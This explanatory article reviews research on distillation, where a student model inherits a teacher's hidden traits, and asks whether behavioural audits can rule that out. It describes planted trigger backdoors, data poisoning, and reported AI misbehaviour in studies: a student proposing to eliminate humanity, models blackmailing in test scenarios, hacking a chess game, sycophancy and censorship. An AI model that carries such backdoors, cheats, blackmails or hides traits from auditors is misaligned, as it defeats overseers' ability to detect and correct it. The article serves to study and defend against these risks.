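# Can behavioural testing show that a distilled AI model did not inherit its teacher's hidden traits?

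## What would it mean to certify that a student did not inherit a trait?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it because it is cheap. A small student can acquire much of a large teacher's skill and costs less to run, and developers can also train the next version of a model partly on text that the last version wrote. But a student can also acquire other traits, such as favourite answers or, in bad cases, a readiness to give harmful advice. Since 2025, researchers have shown that this can happen even when nobody can find a trace of those traits in the training data. Developers therefore have reason to test a student for traits they did not mean to pass on. Whether any test could justify the statement "this student did not inherit that trait" depends on how traits pass from teacher to student and on what the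 statement means.

### Sequence distillation and logit distillation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In sequence distillation the student trains on text sampled from the teacher in this way. In logit distillation it trains to match the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position. Take a prompt that asks for a continuation of 145, 267, 389, and a teacher with a weakness for owls. With invented figures, one position of the training data looks like this:

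| Candidate for the next token | Teacher's probability | What the student gets in sequence distillation | What the student gets in logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 6% | "412" | 6% |
| 398 | 5% | – | 5% |
| 500 | 4% | – | 4% |
| owl | 0.001% | – | 0.001% |

In sequence distillation, the student's training data shows only that 412 came up, and it takes many samples to reflect the teacher's probabilities. In logit distillation, the student receives the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The probability for "owl" may be well above what an ordinary model would assign, even though no owl appears in the text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this effect in small research models. They gave a teacher a preference for bears and had it score text that they had screened for references to animals. Words related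 to bears were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were in the original model.

In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Developers increasingly use this method in the later stages of training. It leaves no teacher-written text to filter.

### The owl experiment and the misaligned teacher

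Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) coined the term "subliminal learning" in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The term describes a student acquiring a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait. Co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley recounts in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* that the team discovered this by accident while studying a chatbot that had started acting somewhat like an internet troll after training on flawed code. When asked for random numbers, the chatbot kept producing 666 and 420. The team removed the provocative numbers and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model began to show the same persona.

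The main experiment uses a milder trait. The researchers create a teacher by instructing a base model, in the best-known case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discard every completion that does not fit a strict format, leaving only digits and separators. Then they fine-tune (train further) a fresh copy of the base model, without the owl instruction, on those numbers. Finally, they ask this student about its favourite animal in several different wordings.

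Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the journal's press release, reports that the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. An earlier news report, Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, gives 12% as the rate before training. Cloud and colleagues used both comparisons. The untrained model gives the starting rate, and the control student shows that training on numbers does not by itself produce a preference for owls.

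The team repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees, and also replaced the numbers with computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. In another version, they used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers, and kept only reasoning that reached the correct result and looked benign. Its students still became misaligned. One, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering. Students of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

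Hints that slipped past the filters probably don't explain most of the transmission. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints in three ways: they asked other language models to classify the data, put the data in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from reading, and went through many examples by hand. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Sztyber-Betley does mention that the owl teacher often produced 121, the number of the snowy owl plate in *Birds of America*, so a few of the numbers may have had a meaning. But if such associations were the main cause, students built on other models should pick up the trait too, and in these experiments they generally did not. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which transmitted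 traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

Tang and colleagues have weakened the apparent safety rule that a student inherits nothing from a teacher in another model family. With sequence distillation in Pythia, a family of small research models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model had a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students still had a stronger preference than every control. Their median gain was under one point, but the largest was 61. With on-policy logit distillation, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. A shared base model therefore matters a great deal when students train on sampled text, but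 a different base model does not guarantee that a student inherits nothing.

The form of distillation matters too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained misaligned teachers from Meta's Llama 3.1 and distilled them on ordinary questions, using a second AI system to remove any misaligned text the teachers wrote. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. The rate was 58% for students trained on the sampled text, 72% for students trained on the full probabilities, and 67% for on-policy students, which received no text from the teacher. When the researchers replaced the ordinary questions with mathematics problems, the rate for students trained on sampled text fell to 26%, less than half the earlier figure, although both sets of training text look harmless.

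Sztyber-Betley calls the effect weak and says that not all AI-written paragraphs contain a hidden message. That is fair as a general description, but it does not help a developer decide whether a particular student inherited a trait.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher did. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, in the respect in which the teacher had changed.

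Suppose the student is trained with a squared-error loss and starts from the same parameters θ₀ as the teacher. The teacher takes one small step to reduce some loss L, which moves its parameters to θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction in which L falls fastest. On an input x, its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about εJ(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. The student takes a step of size α to close this gap, which shifts its parameters by αε times the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. To first order, this changes the student's value of L by −αε times the average of ‖J(x)d‖². A squared length is never negative, so L falls or stays the same, whatever the inputs x are. If the teacher learned the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl", the student's loss on that sentence will tend to fall even though it trained on numbers.

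The theorem's assumptions are strict, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledged when readers questioned them online. Teacher and student must share a starting point, each must be one gradient step away from it, the student must train on logits, and the outputs must be unfiltered. The owl experiment meets only the first requirement. One reader correctly objected that the guarantee allows a change of almost zero. A co-author replied that ruling out movement in the wrong direction is already informative, but conceded, "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results". *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the proof holds near the shared starting point, but that once the teacher has moved far away, nothing ensures that the student's later steps keep pointing towards the teacher.

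Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect survives many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned from real digits. The student began with the same starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing gives about 10%. The pull towards the teacher's skill was tiny at each step but positive on 78% of them. When the researchers removed that pull from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. The training curve would therefore not have distinguished the student that inherited the skill from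 the one that did not.

### Why inspecting the data is not enough

The data could still look suspicious to a better detector, and a developer could test it by training a throwaway model on it. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where even this test fails. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming a grading script, under a prompt that made passing the script its only goal. A student trained on these alone gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as an untrained one. The team then mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt until the poisoned ones made up a fifth of the data. Misalignment rose to 16% under the special prompt but did not change under a normal one.

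Their explanation is that the task and the special prompt always occur together in the poisoned set, so nothing in training pushes the model to link the bad behaviour to the prompt. The clean examples provide the contrast needed to learn that link. A dataset can therefore pass inspection, and even a trial run, and still do harm when combined with other data.

The *Nature* paper, as quoted by Live Science, concludes that safety evaluations may have to cover the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. But a developer often knows little about how someone else's teacher model was made, and can examine only the student.

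### Dispositions, triggers and audits

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the word fits the traits of language models. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, and a model can likewise have a trait without currently showing it. The student that inherited a preference for owls still has that preference while summarising a contract.

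Some traits show up in almost any relevant conversation, but a conditional trait appears only when a particular feature of the input or situation, its trigger, is present. A conditional trait is a backdoor if somebody planted it on purpose and knows the trigger. Triggers can also form unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) distilled a preference for wolves into Qwen2.5 through number sequences. Every training example began with Qwen's standard system prompt, the line of instructions that tells the model its name and role. The student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. The prompt became a trigger because it was present throughout training.

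Similarly, in the founding work, Cloud and colleagues were better able to bring out Qwen students' animal preferences when they put a phrase such as "Here are 3 numbers" before the question, so that it resembled the training data. They could do this because they knew what the training data was.

Nief and colleagues read this sensitivity as a sign that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they obtained transfer while training all of a model's weights. Either way, the fragility offers little reassurance to someone testing a student, because a test can easily miss a trait that disappears when one line of the prompt changes.

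In a behavioural audit, the auditor examines a model only through its outputs. The audit may consist of a fixed set of questions, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or an open-ended investigation in which the auditor follows up anything odd. The auditor does not look at the model's weights or internal activity, the training data or the teacher.

### Three claims an auditor might make

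Suppose the audit turns up nothing. The auditor could report this in at least three ways, and the differences are large.

"We saw no sign of the trait" is a statement about the audit, and it could be true even if the auditor had asked only one question. Its strength as evidence about the student depends on the audit's sensitivity, which is the probability that the audit finds a trait of this kind when the trait is present.

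Statistics can support the claim that a student rarely shows the trait on inputs like those tested. The auditor draws test inputs at random from some population, such as customers' questions, and the number of clean answers sets a limit on how common the trait can be in that population. The limit applies only to the population sampled. An auditor who questioned the wolf student without the system prompt could ask a million questions and correctly report that wolves come up in about one answer in eight, but that report would be badly wrong for the same student running with the standard prompt.

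To certify that a student did not inherit a specified trait is to state, with a known and small chance of error, that the student lacks it. The claim must cover every circumstance in which the student might run, including those the auditor did not think of, because a student that shows the trait only under a rare trigger still has it. For some purposes, a developer needs only the weaker claim that the trait is rare on ordinary inputs. If the worry is that a customer-service model sometimes recommends the wrong product, it may be enough to know that it rarely does so on customers' questions. This is not enough for a backdoor, because a person who knows the trigger can enter it deliberately, however rarely it occurs in ordinary questions.

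Certifying absence also requires a baseline. Models name owls and wolves even when they have inherited nothing, and the untrained Llama model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Saying that a student inherited a trait means that it would have behaved differently if its teacher had lacked the trait. The natural way to check this is to train a placebo student in the same way from a teacher without the trait. Tang and colleagues did this for logit distillation, using placebo teachers that came from the same base model and trained on the same sort of documents, but with no animals in them. The trait is then absent if, in every circumstance, the student shows it no more than the placebo student does. Some of the gains they measured were under one percentage point, so an auditor would also have to specify how small a difference counts as none.

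### Named and unknown traits

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which trait to look for. With a named trait, the auditor can write questions about it and compare the student's answers with those of a placebo student. Even then, the named trait may not exactly match what the student inherited. Cloud and colleagues found that students of owl-loving teachers also came to like other birds more. A reader who reproduced the owl experiment found that the student also said "owl" more often when asked for its *least* favourite animal, so it was unclear whether the student had acquired a preference or only a habit of producing the word. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in tests with images, where students moved towards the teacher's concept, such as cats, largely regardless of whether the teacher loved or hated it. A test for fondness alone could therefore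 miss part of what the student inherited. Some traits may not transfer at all (Cloud and colleagues failed to pass on a tendency to seek wealth), but an auditor cannot assume this in advance.

Ruling out an unknown trait is much harder, because no list of questions covers everything the teacher might have passed on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method, STIFLE, that can identify a subliminally transferred trait without a prior description of it. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the proof assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks. Traits that appear only under a trigger violate that assumption, and the paper leaves them to future work.

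## Which trigger-dependent and context-dependent traits pass from teacher to student?

Conditional traits are hard to test for, but that matters to an auditor only if students inherit them, and there is some reason to expect that they usually don't. The owl teacher had its preference while writing numbers, so the preference could affect every number. But a teacher with a backdoor behaves like an ordinary model until someone enters the trigger, so its output without the trigger may give a student almost nothing to copy.

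Planted traits that depend on a trigger usually don't pass to students that train on a modest amount of sampled text. They do pass to many students that train on the teacher's probabilities, and to many whose training prompts contain the trigger. Transfer is harder to predict for traits that nobody planted, because they often occur alongside habits that show in ordinary text.

### Refusal backdoors through four channels

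Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They planted a refusal backdoor in two teachers, one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and one from Google's Gemma family. A teacher with this backdoor answers normally but refuses any request that contains the trigger, even a harmless one. Both teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. Each then taught two students, a fresh copy of the model it came from and a smaller model from the same family.

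The students' training data contained no examples of the backdoor in action. It was either 3,000 number sequences or the teacher's answers to 3,000 everyday questions from Dolly, an open collection of human-written instructions. The team used both sequence distillation and logit distillation with each kind of data, which makes four channels. They then gave the students requests containing the trigger, and another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

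| What the student trained on | Triggered refusals, most transferable trigger (average of four students) | Range across the four students | Triggered refusals, average over all four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.8% | 0–1.5% | 2.2% |
| Number sequences, sampled text | 1.1% | 0–2% | 2.1% |
| Everyday answers, sampled text | 1.1% | 0–3% | 1.3% |
| Number sequences, probabilities | 5.0% | 2–9% | 9.9% |
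| Everyday answers, probabilities | 57.5% | 19–85.5% | 31.0% |

After sequence distillation, the students refused about as rarely as models with no teacher. After logit distillation on everyday answers, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5% of requests containing the most transferable trigger, and the smaller Qwen student refused 19%. Without the trigger, these students refused only 4% to 6% of requests, so they had inherited the trigger condition along with the behaviour.

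The 57.5% average overstates the risk from an ordinary backdoor. De Muri and colleagues found in 2025 that common backdoors mostly fail to pass through distillation, but that an attacker can make some that do. The most transferable trigger is one of the kind that an attacker can make to pass through. For the other three, the average after logit distillation on everyday answers was about 22%, which is still far above the original models' rate and too high for a developer to ignore. Mansurov and colleagues trained most students only once, so the figure for any one student could be partly luck. But logit distillation on everyday answers produced more refusals than sequence distillation on the same answers for every student and every trigger.

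The team almost missed the effect because they began with the standard measure in backdoor research, which counts a response only if it contains the planted refusal sentence word for word. By that measure every student scored 0.0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students paraphrased the sentence. Some also invented reasons for refusing. One student, asked to list the best countries to visit, declined, saying the trigger looked like a mistyped year. A reader who didn't know about the backdoor would probably take that answer for ordinary caution.

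### Why an inactive trait leaves little to copy

Mansurov and colleagues ran the same four channels with a trait that has no trigger. They trained teachers on questions from a benchmark and looked for the knowledge in the students. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 50.0% before any training. It scored 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had studied ARC's training questions, and 47.4% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had not. So even strings of numbers carried something useful about science questions, while neither numbers nor full English answers carried the backdoor in sampled form. (The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, but they already scored 78% and 89% at the start.)

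Their explanation is that benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities at many points in many texts, whereas a backdoor barely changes them where the trigger is absent. The theorem of Cloud and colleagues is consistent with this, because the gain it guarantees depends on J(x)d, the effect of the teacher's change on its outputs for the training inputs. Backdoor training usually includes clean examples (half of the data here), which push the teacher to keep its old outputs when there is no trigger. On such inputs J(x)d is close to zero, and so is the guaranteed gain.

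How readily a student picks up a backdoor's near-zero effect on ordinary text depends on the form of distillation. Suppose the backdoor has raised the teacher's probability for some token from 1.0% to 1.2% on ordinary text. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities receives this difference directly, at every position where it occurs. A student trained on samples gets about two extra occurrences in a thousand draws, which chance variation easily hides. Averaged over many draws, both methods pull the student in the same direction, because the samples follow the teacher's probabilities, but sampled text is much noisier. A backdoor that fails to pass through 3,000 sampled texts might therefore pass through several million.

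The sequence students may already have shifted slightly toward the planted refusal. Mansurov and colleagues measured how probable the refusal sentence was on triggered prompts, whether or not the student produced it. For the larger Gemma model, the typical probability per token rose from about 4% to about 25% after sequence distillation on everyday answers. But they compared these students with the original models rather than with placebo students, so training on any short, plain answers might have had the same effect.

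### A backdoor that passed through numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) did pass a backdoor from teacher to student through number sequences. Several of them had worked on the original owl experiment. Their teacher, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. It answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with the female names it had trained on, and never on prompts with male names or no names.

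This teacher then continued 200,000 number sequences. The researchers dropped the answers that the original model would have given anyway. From the rest, they kept the half whose probability the backdoor training had raised most, which left about 90,000. The students started from the same base model and trained only on the teacher's probabilities for the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence. They therefore never received the teacher's probability for a French word or a name, which is a stricter limit than removing such words from the text.

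Three students, each with its own teacher, answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with a female name, an average of 23.5%. The rate was 0.0% for prompts with a male name or no name. The students also answered in French when prompts used female names that the teacher had not trained on (20.2%) or took a new form (17.3%), so they had learned something more general than a list of names.

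The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but this took 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many as before. The one student trained this way first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers to female names peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

Mansurov and colleagues trained their students far less, on 3,000 examples three times each, or 9,000 in all. The French students went through 90,000 examples sixteen times, or about 1.4 million in all, and they were trained on the teacher's probabilities. If the signal is real but weak, we would therefore expect sequence distillation to fail in the refusal experiments, as it did. That failure is little evidence of what would happen if a developer trained on millions of teacher-written texts.

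The set-ups also differ in which weights they train, and this greatly affected the result. Dubiński and colleagues trained added LoRA weights only in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When they applied LoRA of the same size to the other layers as well, the French rate never rose above 1.0%. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of the weights. *Beyond Owls* itself notes that the attention-only restriction is not standard practice, and no ordinary developer would pick out the examples most typical of a hidden backdoor. The experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial distillation.

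*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason for the sensitivity. It argues that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity that imitates the teacher's. In its experiments, subliminal learning occurred only under low-rank training, the group of methods that includes LoRA. This would fit the weak transfer in fully trained students, but it can't be the full explanation. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of their students' weights, and benchmark knowledge still passed through numbers. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer of animal preferences in the same way.

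The idea of a fixed shift does help explain how a silent trait can get through, because the shift can affect how a model writes a text even when the trait doesn't appear in it. In the experiment with 4.5 million sequences, the teacher was the original model plus one such vector, which made it produce French elsewhere. The researchers also added the vector while the teacher was writing numbers, so it affected how the teacher wrote them even though no French appeared.

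Dubiński and colleagues found stronger transfer for a trait that depends on a situation instead of a word. They steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat in a computer environment where it plays chess against an engine and can win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the probabilities behind this teacher's number sequences attempted to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model attempted it in 10.9% of games, and placebo students in at most 7.3%. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher attempted to hack in at least half of them. The original model already cheated occasionally, so the students only had to do it more often, which is probably easier than learning an arbitrary link between female names and French.

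### When the training prompts contain the trigger

In the experiments so far, the students' training data did not include examples of the backdoor at work. In practice it might, because developers often take their prompts from public sources, where an attacker may have placed some that contain the trigger. Some triggers, such as a false claim by the user, are also common enough to appear in any large collection of prompts.

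*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students inherit a trigger-dependent refusal in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The teachers refused requests that contained a meaningless trigger string, and smaller models of the same family trained on the teachers' answers and probabilities for 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students were about as likely to give the planted refusal to the trigger as to other meaningless strings, with a difference of under half a percentage point in every family.

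The result from Sumit and colleagues looks more reassuring than the 22% that Mansurov and colleagues found for ordinary triggers after logit distillation, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Sumit and colleagues always used students that were different models from their teachers. More importantly, they counted only responses that began with the exact planted sentence, so they may have missed some paraphrased refusals. Mansurov and colleagues got 0% on a similar measure for students that were in fact refusing.

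But when 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, always in the same place in the request, students in all three model families refused at least 95% of triggered requests. When the trigger's place varied, the refusal rate was 16% for Qwen, 47% for Llama and 79% for Gemma.

Sumit and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the teachers. They trained more students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger in a fixed place, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so for them the 150 visible refusals were enough and the rest of the teacher's output added little. The Qwen student, the smallest, did not learn the backdoor without a teacher.

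A student that inherits a backdoor in this way may not respond to the same inputs as its teacher. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger in one place refused 44% to 89% of requests where it appeared elsewhere. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of such requests, although they refused at least 85% of requests with the trigger in its usual place. The Qwen teachers trained in this way refused when almost any odd string appeared in the usual place, while their students refused for 44% of the wrong strings. An auditor who knows exactly what triggers the teacher's backdoor therefore has only a rough idea of what triggers the student's.

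*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that when a small share of the prompts contained the trigger, on-policy distillation passed on planted conditional traits more strongly than older methods did.

A developer could in principle find 150 strange refusals by reading the data. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed the visible behaviour but kept the situation that triggers it. The trait was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true. A model that says yes to everything would look sycophantic on a crude test. To cancel out any such uniform tendency, Madl measured how much the preference for agreeing rose on false claims and subtracted how much it rose on true ones.

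The teacher was a small Gemma model trained to agree with claims and to answer neutrally when there was no claim. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for replies to new claims, but Madl removed words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the calculation, so nothing in training directly pushed the student to say them. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect (60% to 67% over three runs), compared with 77% when those words were included.

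Madl tested whether the remaining words revealed the teacher's attitude by also masking the words that the model represents as most similar to the agreement and correction words. This lowered the figure only to 0.59. Masking up to a thousand of the words that best predicted the teacher's stance did not remove the trait either. The trait also passed to students in the Qwen family, as did the opposite habit of contradicting the user. Across these combinations, the students acquired between 0.49 and 0.69 of the teacher's effect.

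The experiment is limited because every training prompt still contained a claim by the user. Only the most obvious words were missing, so the student was exposed to how the teacher's probabilities changed in exactly the situation that brings out the trait. Madl describes the experiment with this limit and notes that nobody has measured how far such a behaviour would pass through entirely unrelated data. The French backdoor result is the closest to that measurement, but it involves a different trait and a lower rate. The limit offers little reassurance for a trigger as common as a mistaken user, because almost any realistic set of prompts contains people who are wrong about something.

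### Traits that nobody planted

Planted backdoors are convenient for research because the researchers know the trigger. But whoever plants one also trains the teacher to behave normally when the trigger is absent. A context-dependent trait that arises by accident has had no such training to confine it to its context.

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied two such traits in Gemini. One is date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when given a document from that year. The other is blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team's earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage at which a model trains on example answers. If another model wrote those answers, SFT is a form of sequence distillation.

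The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied only the source of the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student showed both date confusion and blackmail. It showed neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models, or on answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. A third trait, a tendency to express distress when told repeatedly that it is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

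They then looked for the prompts responsible. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. When the team replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion went away, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. The results for blackmail were similar with the 5% of prompts whose answers involved role-play. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it readily plays roles, and that the student inherits this broader habit. For date confusion, they suggest that the trait fits the rest of Gemini's way of answering, so the student adopts it unless some examples show a different response.

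Most developers would first try deleting the suspicious examples. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* describes similar trouble with other broad behaviours. Removing the documents that classifiers or AI judges had picked out often worked worse than removing documents at random.

Google DeepMind takes its results as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, which weakens that argument. Ordinary generalisation from mild, hard-to-spot examples still seems more likely, since the answers were full texts on everyday subjects. The cause matters little to someone testing the finished student, because the trait is there either way and filtering did not remove it.

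A replication with openly available models found the same pattern across model families. Google's Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in a version of the test scenario. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did so about 5% of the time before training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, and about 26% of the time afterwards. Removing the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. However, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers did not pick up the trait, and blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

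The replication also covered political censorship, which appears only in conversations about certain subjects. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics sensitive in China. The student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained, denied about 1% before distillation. An AI classifier found only four China-sensitive items in the 20,000 training examples. With those removed, the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to roughly 5%.

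Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) obtained the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They work for CTGT, which promotes its own distilled finance models on the same page as the paper and so has a commercial interest in showing that distillation from Chinese models is safe. The student, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on financial reasoning from the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

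The test pairs each question on a sensitive subject with one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored every answer for censorship on a scale from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about political topics, the teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question than on its counterpart. The difference was −1.4 points for the student and +0.4 for the untouched GPT-OSS model. On all 152 pairs, which also covered economic events such as bank failures, the teacher's difference was 32 points, while the student stayed close to the untouched model.

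CTGT's interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but both findings can be true. The Llama student trained on answers to general prompts and had no settled way of answering political questions. GPT-OSS had already been through its developer's full training and then saw only finance problems, which give a censoring teacher little to censor. No experiment has yet separated the effect of the student's earlier training from that of the prompts. Full training alone is probably not enough protection, because Nemotron had also been through it and still picked up some of Gemma's blackmail behaviour.

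A developer who distils a narrow skill into a finished model therefore has more reason for optimism than one who builds a new assistant from a teacher's general answers. But CTGT's result itself comes from a behavioural test of 304 questions, which would have missed censorship that appears only under conditions those questions did not include.

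## Why can a student pass standard tests and still carry the trait?

A fixed set of questions can miss a trait even if nobody has planted a trigger and the student isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training may have linked the trait to details that the questions lack, such as a topic, a format or a system prompt. The student may also have acquired a similar trait to the one the auditor is testing for, or it may respond differently to anything that looks like a test.

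### Cues left over from training

The clearest demonstrations come from research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour tend to behave badly in general. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The simplest remedy is to mix good examples into the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this and other remedies remove the misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts.

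In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They trained models on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked each model eight open-ended questions of the kind used to detect emergent misalignment, repeating each question 100 times. None of the models gave a misaligned answer when the questions had their ordinary wording.

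Each question also had a version about fish or the sea. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip. The same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran both standard tests would have seen nothing wrong.

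The effect was larger with insecure code. Here the team mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the same questions twice, once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code in its training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, same questions with the coding prompt |
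|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The averages rise with the share of insecure code, but the rates for some individual questions don't always. For instance, when the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the rate under the coding prompt fell at some points as that share rose. An auditor therefore can't assume that a question that exposes a badly affected model will also expose a mildly affected one, or vice versa.

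A developer who noticed the misalignment would probably try more training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues did this with models they had first trained only on insecure code. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions was close to zero. Under the coding prompt it was 0.41%, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. The extra training therefore removed most of the misalignment, and the remainder might be tolerable for some products. But the developer could not have learned from the standard questions how much remained.

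Safety training can leave much of a trait in place even when a model passes chat-like tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more generally. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they acted as agents.

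Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by saying that bad examples can change the model's behaviour overall or teach it to behave badly in contexts like those of the examples. Good examples counteract the overall change because they show good behaviour in almost every context, but they have less effect on the context-specific behaviour because few of them contain the relevant context. Clarke and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why diluting their poisoned data strengthened its effect.

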